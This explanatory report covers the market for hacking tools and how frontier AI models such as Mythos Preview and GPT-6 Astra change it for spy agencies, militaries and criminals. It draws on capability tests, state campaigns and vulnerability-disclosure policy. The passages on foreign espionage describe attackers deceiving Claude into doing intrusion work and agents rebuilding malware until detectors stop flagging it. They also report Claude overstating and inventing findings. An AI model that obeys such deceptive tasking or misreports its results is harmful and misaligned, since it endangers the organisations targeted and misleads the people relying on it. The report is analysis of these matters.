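# Demand for AI hacking tools from intelligence agencies, militaries and criminals, and its effect on access to models

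## What hacking tools are, who has bought them and what AI models can now do

AI hacking tools are AI models that can find flaws in computer systems and use them to break in with little human help. Intelligence agencies, militaries and criminals were paying for this ability long before AI could supply it. Intelligence agencies wanted to read other people's secrets, militaries to disrupt enemy systems, and criminals to steal. During 2026, the most capable models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, reached a professional standard in much of this work. Both companies withhold the strongest hacking functions from the general public. Governments are now also considering who should have them, and some want to use the models as well as restrict them.

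### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do something they have no permission to do. An exploit is the working code or series of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or cause damage. Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills, and plenty of flaws never lead to an exploit. Many can crash a program but do nothing more useful to an attacker.

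A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists and even careful owners are exposed. Zero-days get most of the attention, but attackers often don't need them. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to "N-days", flaws that the maker has announced and fixed but many owners have not yet patched. Attackers can study the fix to locate the flaw.

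For decades, attacks were limited by a shortage of skilled people. Many flaws went unnoticed for years because only a few experts could find and exploit them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits. Once a researcher had found a usable flaw, writing the exploit took a median of 22 days. The exploits then lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. So a buyer could get years of use from one expert's month of work or could lose the exploit quickly, and had to keep experts available either way.

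### The trade before AI

The richest governments hired those experts themselves. Barton Gellman and Ellen Nakashima reported in The Washington Post in 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency designed most of its implants (hidden software left on a target's machine) in-house. The agency's budget that year also set aside $25.1 million for covert purchases of vulnerabilities from private sellers.

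Brokers sell to the same customers, mostly governments. They buy exploits from independent researchers, and some publish what they will pay. In *Shopping For Zero-Days* (2012), Andy Greenberg of Forbes put the price of an exploit for the iPhone's operating system at $100,000 to $250,000. In 2015 the American broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By January 2019 its top price for an iPhone exploit was $2 million, and that September it offered $2.5 million for an Android attack that worked without the owner touching the phone. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, advertised $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024. The highest offer came from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. In September 2023 it raised its price for an iPhone or Android exploit from $200,000 to $20 million and said that its end user was a country outside NATO.

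These figures are the most that brokers offered, and a broker gains publicity from a high offer even if it never pays it. Confirmed payments are rare and lower. Senator Dianne Feinstein said in 2017 that the FBI had paid $900,000 to get into the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California. Prices also rose partly because Apple and Google made their phones much harder to break into over the same years. Even so, the lists show fairly clearly what customers wanted. The highest offers were for silent access to phones, which spies need far more than thieves do.

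Spyware firms sold hacking as a finished service, so even a police force with no hackers of its own could buy it. The best known is the Israeli company NSO Group, whose product Pegasus takes over phones. Nicole Perlroth of The New York Times reported in 2016 that NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 installation fee, or $115,000 a phone for the first ten.

Criminals bought in a much cheaper market. Some specialise in breaking into company networks and selling access to others, who then steal data or demand a ransom. KELA, an Israeli firm that monitors criminal forums, counted more than 1,000 such offers in the year to June 2021, with an average price of $5,400 and a median of $1,000. Most relied on stolen passwords or unpatched machines. A gang that could get into an ordinary business for about $1,000 had little reason to spend $1 million or more on a zero-day.

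### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They then left it to work as an agent, using tools and taking many steps without further instructions, and ran many copies in parallel. The model found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

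The change from the previous model was largest in exploitation. Anthropic had earlier given Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test. The target was a stand-in for one part of Firefox and lacked some of the real browser's protections, so the test covered only one stage of an attack. In a second test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst failure it could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

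Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, but the result matters for the old shortage of skilled people because the work no longer needed a specialist. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models will probably acquire it too.

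Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders could check few of its results at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so the company withheld their details. Contractors it hired to review 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The model also sometimes failed. For example, it found a serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but could not build a working exploit for it.

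In June the company published a test of Mythos Preview on N-days. It used flaws that the makers of Windows and Firefox had announced in January and February, after the model's training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model crashed Windows with 18 of 21 flaws in the system's core, the first within 31 minutes. It also built eight Windows exploits that gave an attacker greater control of the machine. The slowest took 5.7 hours, and the eight cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. For Firefox it built eight working exploits from 18 fixes.

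### How large the jump was

Sceptics replied that Anthropic was overselling, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, considers finding flaws and exploiting them separately and reaches a different answer for each.

The jump in exploitation ability was real. Epoch combined about fifteen standard tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the disagreement arose because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were too easy to separate the two models.

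It was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in practice. Across 21 notable organisations, the count of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just promised up to $100 million in free use of the model to people looking for flaws, and a search on that budget might have found much the same with older models. The best natural test was curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

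Defenders get most of what they need from finding flaws, because a maker can fix a flaw without exploiting it. Attackers also need a working exploit, and the model had improved most at developing those.

### The Zero Energy test

Besides using an exploit, an attacker has to find a way through a network of many machines and recover when something fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable at a given time), measures how well models do this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range named The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had built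 in a route through it.

The institute's next big test, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It had no planted attack route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI followed many standard defensive practices and expected the test to stay difficult for some time.

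The first time AISI used the task, it tested three OpenAI models without human help, and two of them broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November shortly before its release, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time, although AISI thought more time or different instructions might have helped it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

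Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a fuller account of how the models worked and of what limits the result. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built tools of their own, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Several conditions made their task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the measures that stop or detect misuse. A member of the public who asked the released model for the same thing would meet refusals and monitoring.
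- The network had automated security controls but no active defenders, so nobody was there to notice an intruder and respond. The test therefore could not show whether the models would escape detection or keep their access.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

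The setup error matters most for the claim that a model can break into a company from outside, because the models in effect started partly inside. AISI plans to test the two stages separately. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. Neither the error nor the range's limits explain the gap between the July model and its successors, since all three faced the same range. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April.

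Other tests of GPT-6 Astra are more mixed. OpenAI reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports perfect average scores in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evading detection, the model scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This appears to conflict with AISI's result, and the most likely explanation is that "hardened" has no agreed scale and the two tested against different defences.

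### Cost, speed and the number of targets

For a buyer, the first thing the models change is cost. The $2.5 million that Zerodium offered in 2019 for one way into an Android phone would pay for nearly 15,000 runs at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. But Zerodium wanted silent entry to a well-defended phone, and no published test shows a model producing that for a few hundred dollars. Buyers also have to pay for runs that fail. One of the runs that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, and the whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. That is still far less than an expert's annual salary, and the search also produced several dozen other findings.

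Speed matters most for flaws that are already public. Owners need time to install a fix because they often have to test it first and take systems offline. Attackers used to need days or weeks to turn the same fix into an exploit. If that takes hours, many more machines are still unpatched when the exploit is ready. There is less evidence about speed in attacks on whole networks. Some reports contrasted the five months AISI spent building the Zero Energy network with the five hours the fastest run took to break into it, but neither figure shows how long a human team would have needed to break in.

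AI models may also let one buyer attack more targets at once. An expert team can work on only a few networks at a time, but a buyer can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. The UK's NCSC, in its assessment of the threat up to 2027, thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of states and other groups to break into systems. NCSC New Zealand, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, also expects attackers to exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale. The increase in targets is the least tested of the changes, because no published trial has sent many copies of a model against many defended networks. Irregular's evasion score suggests that detection is one limit. An attacker who works on a thousand networks and is clumsy on half of them will get noticed, and defenders who notice will fix the flaw for everyone. A criminal who has already collected a ransom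 may not mind that, but a spy who hoped to stay for years would lose access.

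## Why intelligence agencies want these models

Intelligence agencies break into networks to read what is on them, and they want to keep that access for as long as they can. This depends on secrecy, because an owner who notices an intruder can shut the intruder out, work out what was taken and perhaps plant false information. So an agency will often pass up a quick result that would reveal its presence.

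Intelligence agencies were automating parts of their hacking well before AI agents existed. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group, which the FBI calls QTFY, that built a platform for scanning other people's networks and an accompanying relay system. The group operated from May 2018 to June 2026. It worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The US Justice Department lists NASA and the Senate among the group's targets. QTFY's engineers had automated the search for ways into networks, but people still had to do most of the work that followed, much of which AI models can now do.

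### What a model offers a spy

An intelligence agency wants to read far more networks than its teams can work on, and useful information is often in unlikely places. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted ministries, embassies, makers of drone parts and at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, through which it could reach travelling officials and drone manufacturers. An agency short of experts might not assign them to a hotel supplier in the hope that the right guest checks in, but the attempt takes little staff time when AI agents do most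 of the work.

According to a Bloomberg report that Lee cites, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other freely available models to scout targets and develop malware. The report's count doesn't show how many attacks succeeded, so the gain in intelligence could be much smaller.

Models also reduce the need for specialists. Even models older than Mythos Preview could write a sophisticated exploit in hours when researchers guided them, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis. An agency that needs fewer specialists saves on wages, has fewer people who need security clearances, and lowers the risk of leaks because fewer people know about each operation.

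Spy agencies have long collected more data than their analysts can read, and much of it is dull. A model that can sort stolen data by what an analyst is likely to care about makes it worth stealing more. The Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from one North African government authority alone.

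The same ability is useful for defense, because many of these agencies also protect their own government's networks. An agency that uses a model to search its own systems finds flaws it can fix, and gets a fair idea of what a rival with a similar model would find.

Models are less suited to another need of intelligence agencies, which is avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far weaker at evading detection than at breaking in. The Russian group partly addressed this by having agents check whether security products flagged its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer flagged it. Anthropic says that, at least in theory, a capable attacker could do this faster than defenders can update their detection. That would help a spy stay in a network longer, though Anthropic gives no figures for how long the group kept its access.

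A spy who uses a commercial model also risks exposure by the company that runs it. Anthropic could describe the Russian group's work in detail because the group had done it through Anthropic's service. An agency that wants to keep an operation secret therefore has good reason to prefer a model it can run itself. Lee writes that Chinese developers do not publish reports on the criminal use of their models, which makes attacks made with those models harder to trace.

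### The NSA and Mythos

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has two jobs. It intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks, and it protects the networks that carry American military and classified information. A report that the NSA "uses Mythos" could refer to either job, but the public evidence is much better for the second.

In April 2026 Axios reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had tried to cut the company off in a dispute over military uses of its models (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). One source said use was also spreading elsewhere in the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model. Other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems, and the NSA may have been doing the same.

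In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations, which involve breaking into someone else's systems to spy, disrupt or destroy. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the arrangement, who predicted that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations or only setting up the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

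Some later reports left out that uncertainty. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* said the agency was apparently using the model for offensive purposes. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, is more careful, reporting that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and had by then begun to explore offensive use. This account seems the most plausible. The American government and its adversaries run many of the same Microsoft products, so a flaw found in one of them is useful for both defense and offense, and the agency doesn't have to decide in advance which to use it for.

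In August The New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* summarises the report. The evaluation is the best public evidence of the agency's interest in foreign targets, but it does not show that the NSA has used the model in an operation. An agency that knows which software a foreign ministry runs can look for flaws in its own copy without touching the ministry's network.

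The same month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," Defense One reports. This is the only statement from a named NSA official. Kosiba did not name any company or say which models the agency already used or whether it had received an unreleased one. "Access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy on government machines or receiving a model to test classified networks. The agency also had a new official reason to ask, since a June executive order had given it a central part in testing frontier models.

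The stronger claims about the NSA have weaker sources. An official has said on the record that the agency wants the models. Several anonymous sources say it uses Mythos on American networks. The evidence for offensive work comes from the Financial Times' two sources and the officials who spoke to The New York Times, and none of these accounts describes a break-in to a foreign network.

### Senator Warner's claim

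Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The Economist repeated the remark, and it spread online, where many readers took it to mean that an AI model had defeated the country's best-protected networks.

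Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, wrote on X on 21 June that he had quoted Warner accurately, but that a US official had since told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd (the date is from IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*). The work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports this correction and, separately, that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to a newer version of the model.

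An unnamed US official gave an even narrower account, telling the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

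After the corrections, all sides agree that this was an authorised test, but not on whether the model broke into anything. Warner said it did, while the official would confirm only that it found flaws. Nobody has published how many systems it examined, how serious the flaws were or how much access the testers gave it at the start. The Zero Energy test showed that starting access matters a great deal. Even if the model only found flaws, that would interest a spy agency. If a model can find flaws in classified American networks within hours, it could probably find them in foreign networks too, and a rival with a comparable model could find them in American networks.

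### What foreign services have done

There is more evidence of actual break-ins by foreign services, mostly because the victims and the security companies have reasons to publish. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case that drew wide attention to the subject. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations. It judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims.

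The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They had deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a stolen database and grading the contents by intelligence value, and a person then reviewed the results in five to 20 minutes.

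Those figures measure how the work was divided, and they can mislead. People still ran the operation, even if they did only 10% of the work. They chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attack, approved the use of stolen passwords and settled what to take. The tools were mostly ordinary ones that security testers use, so the campaign was new mainly in how much it ran at once.

Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything. This is especially serious for an intelligence agency, because a false finding that gets past the check could end up in a briefing for a minister. Anthropic's account also calls for some caution. The company names no victims and does not explain how it tied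 the group to the Chinese state, so outsiders cannot check either point from the report. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI for cyber defence and the report ends by recommending it.

Evidence for the next prominent case came from the attackers' own files, so it did not depend on an AI company's word alone. In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream published an analysis of what it called a near-autonomous attack on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had found the files in an online archive, and eCommerceNews Asia put their number at 1,395. Over about four days in July, up to eight AI agents worked in parallel through 12 waves of attacks. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN story, reports that the attackers mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records.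 The agents also scanned the nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack the next day but said that the hackers had combined manual operations with AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Dream's evidence is compatible with this. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports the firm as saying that the agents adapted without human intervention during the attack, but that building such a system takes careful adjustment and more work than just running a model. On this account, skilled people prepared the attack instead of carrying it out.

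The attacker's identity is also uncertain. The files contained simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and experts suspected a Chinese operator. Dream did not link the attack to a state or a known group, and Taiwan said only that it came from overseas. Personnel records and a nuclear regulator are the sort of targets a spy agency would choose, but a private contractor hoping to sell to one might choose them too.

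Several other cases from 2026 support this. In June, researchers at Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing logs of a campaign against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek. The campaign also hit financial firms, which suggests that its motives were mixed. Greig's *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* (2026) describes a narrower use of AI. The security firm Bitdefender found that hackers it believed to be Chinese had used AI while developing their malware, in an operation against Central Asian governments that had run for nearly a year. Of all these cases, this one is probably the closest to the classic espionage aim of keeping long-term access.

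In the most serious and most recent allegation, The New York Times reported on 4 December that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach the systems of several American government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays the story and says that the tool can attack many organisations in rapid succession, but does not say what the hackers took or which model the tool runs on. China routinely denies such accusations.

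None of these reports shows a foreign service using a restricted model. The 2025 campaign took place before Mythos Preview existed, Dream could not tell which model the Taiwan attackers had used, and Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026. Foreign spies have been getting results from models available to almost anyone. They would presumably do better with stronger ones, but limits on the strongest models have not stopped them from using AI for hacking.

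### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

When an agency finds a zero-day, with or without AI, it must either keep the flaw secret and use it, or disclose it to the software's maker, who will then fix it. The choice is hard because people in the agency's own country usually use the same software. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can spy on its targets, but hospitals, banks and ministries at home stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

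The United States decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public and the software's maker submits it to a board of members from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm it could do. The rules favour disclosure in most cases and require the board to review each year any flaw it keeps secret. They also allow exceptions, for example where an agreement with a partner forbids disclosure, so some flaws may never get a full review.

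The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. The figure does not show when the agency told the makers of the affected products, so the NSA could have used some flaws for years before disclosing them.

EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software, is the standard example of what can go wrong. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and obtained extraordinary intelligence. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of some of the agency's tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April. In May the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a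 third of the NHS trusts in England. In June Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated caused about $10 billion in damage.

Both attacks came after the fix was available and hit machines whose owners had not installed it. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been exposed in 2017. The agency would also have given up five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

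### How long a flaw stays private

How much an agency gains by keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon someone else finds it. If the chance that others find it is *r* each year, the chance that it stays private for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

Ablon and Bogart's RAND study put the yearly rate at about 5.7%. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), put it at 15% to 20% for flaws in browsers, Android phones and other widely used software. The 50% in the last row is an assumption, included to show the effect of a much higher rate.

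| Yearly rate | Still private after one year | Still private after three years | Time until half are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | about 12 years |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | about 4 years |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | about 3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 1 year |

An agency with 100 stored flaws would still have about 84 of them to itself after three years at RAND's rate, and 12 or 13 at the assumed rate.

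The formula is too simple in two ways. First, it applies the same rate to every flaw. At 5.7% a year, about 8% of exploits should be lost within 18 months, yet Ablon and Bogart found that a quarter lasted less than that. One likely explanation is that flaws that are easy to find are lost early and hard ones stay private for a long time, so an average rate describes neither well. Second, the formula assumes that each flaw is lost independently of the others. EternalBlue became public through a leak, along with many other tools, without anyone having to rediscover it. An agency that stores more exploits can lose more in a single theft, whatever the value of *r*.

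There are good signs that AI is raising the rate at which different people find the same flaw, though they come from software maintainers, not spy agencies. The Linux project's documentation says that several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered flaws at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, called such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, was getting duplicate reports from independent groups during the embargo period, the short time when a flaw is kept confidential while its maker prepares a fix. Bagnall (2026), in the same paper, gives the only number, a rough estimate that people report maybe a third of valid security flaws in Samba more than once. Samba is free software that does the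 same file-sharing job as the part of Windows that EternalBlue attacked.

Bagnall gives no period for the figure of a third, so it isn't a yearly rate. If a third of private flaws did become known each year, about 30% would still be private after three years. The maintainers are also describing public code that many people search with similar tools, which favours flaws that those tools find easily. A flaw that an agency's experts found in closed software may be much more likely to stay private. But counting on that would be risky, because Mythos Preview found an OpenBSD flaw that people had missed for 27 years.

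### Less hoarding, or faster use

If others are finding the same flaws at a rising rate, agencies have less reason to hoard them. At a rate of 50% a year, a flaw saved for an operation three years away has a one-in-eight chance of still being secret when the agency needs it. The danger at home also grows, because some of the people who find the flaw will be rivals. Replacements are getting cheaper too. Anthropic's whole search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so an agency that gives up one flaw may be able to find another. If this is right, the US board should disclose more flaws, and sooner.

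But disclosure has also become riskier. Bagnall points out that AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a fix, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time. When an agency tells a maker about a flaw, owners who are slow to install the fix may be in more danger for a few weeks than they were before. This gives agencies a reason to prepare disclosures carefully, but only a weak reason to stay silent, because those owners will face the same danger when somebody else reports the flaw.

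The other possibility is that agencies respond by using flaws sooner. An exploit that may be useless next year is just as useful today, and an agency with AI agents to run it can try it on many targets at once. The agency needs the flaw to get into a network, but once it has hidden software or working passwords inside, it can often stay after the maker has fixed the flaw. It could therefore use a flaw widely for a month and then disclose it. It would keep fewer flaws secret and have an excellent disclosure record, even though it was hacking more.

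The available figures on speed fit this second reading but don't prove it. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports data from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. The typical time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 120 days to 80, and about 23% of the exploited flaws were used on or before the day of disclosure. The data cover all kinds of attackers, so criminals could account for most of the change. VulnCheck also confirmed attacks on only 14 of the 1,061 flaws it traced to AI-assisted discovery, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. But that count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and spy agencies try to keep their attacks unnoticed.

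Both pressures probably operate together, and either way agencies are likely to store flaws for less time. The yearly review in the US process then looks slow. Between reviews, about 6% of stored flaws would become known to someone else at RAND's rate, and half would at the assumed rate of 50%.

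## Why militaries want them, and how their needs differ from those of spies

Spies break into networks to learn something, while militaries usually do it to make a network fail, or mislead the people who rely on it, at a moment a commander has chosen. The failure may be temporary, such as radios that go silent for an hour, or permanent, such as wiped computers. Deception leaves the system running but changes what it shows, so that a radar operator, for example, sees an empty sky. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, said at a conference in September 2026 that she wanted to deny an enemy its data "as we go into a kinetic fight", meaning a physical one (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

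Sabotage and spying involve mostly the same steps. An attacker who wants to stop a port's cranes has to get into the port's network, learn its layout and find the machines that control the cranes. A spy interested in the port's cargo would do much the same. Only the last step differs, and it can take seconds, because an administrator's password that lets an intruder read files will often let the intruder delete them too. So an owner who discovers a break-in often can't tell whether the intruder meant to spy or do damage, and has to guess from which systems the intruder chose to break into.

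### Volt Typhoon

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. The main public example is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state. Microsoft first described the group in May 2023, after finding it in organisations in Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI, together with agencies from four allied countries, warned that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

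The American agencies judged with high confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt the physical equipment these organisations run, largely because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. A local water utility has few secrets that Beijing would want, but an army on its way to the Pacific needs civilian ports, railways and electricity. *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), given to Congress in April, called this a strategic shift that would let China disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. General Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking and defends its networks, told senators that Chinese hackers were breaking into infrastructure to prepare for an attack in a crisis (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

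Both officials were asking Congress for support, and there is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has disrupted anything so far. China denies the accusation, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as a tacit admission. Sutton's testimony also shows that spying and preparing for disruption can be hard to tell apart. It puts a second Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, in the same category as Volt Typhoon, although Salt Typhoon is best known for breaking into telephone companies and collecting call records, which looks like espionage. Access to a telephone company would be useful for both spying and disruption.

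AI agents could make pre-positioning easier or less necessary. Hidden access needs constant upkeep because owners change passwords and replace machines, and agents could do that work on far more networks than people can. But if an agent can break into a network within a day, a military has less need to be inside it for years beforehand. It could wait for a crisis to break in, which would mean fewer intrusions in peacetime and a rush of them when they are most dangerous.

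### What a commander needs

A spy whose break-in fails can try again the next day, but a commander who has sent aircraft towards a radar station needs the radar to fail on time and needs to know that it has.

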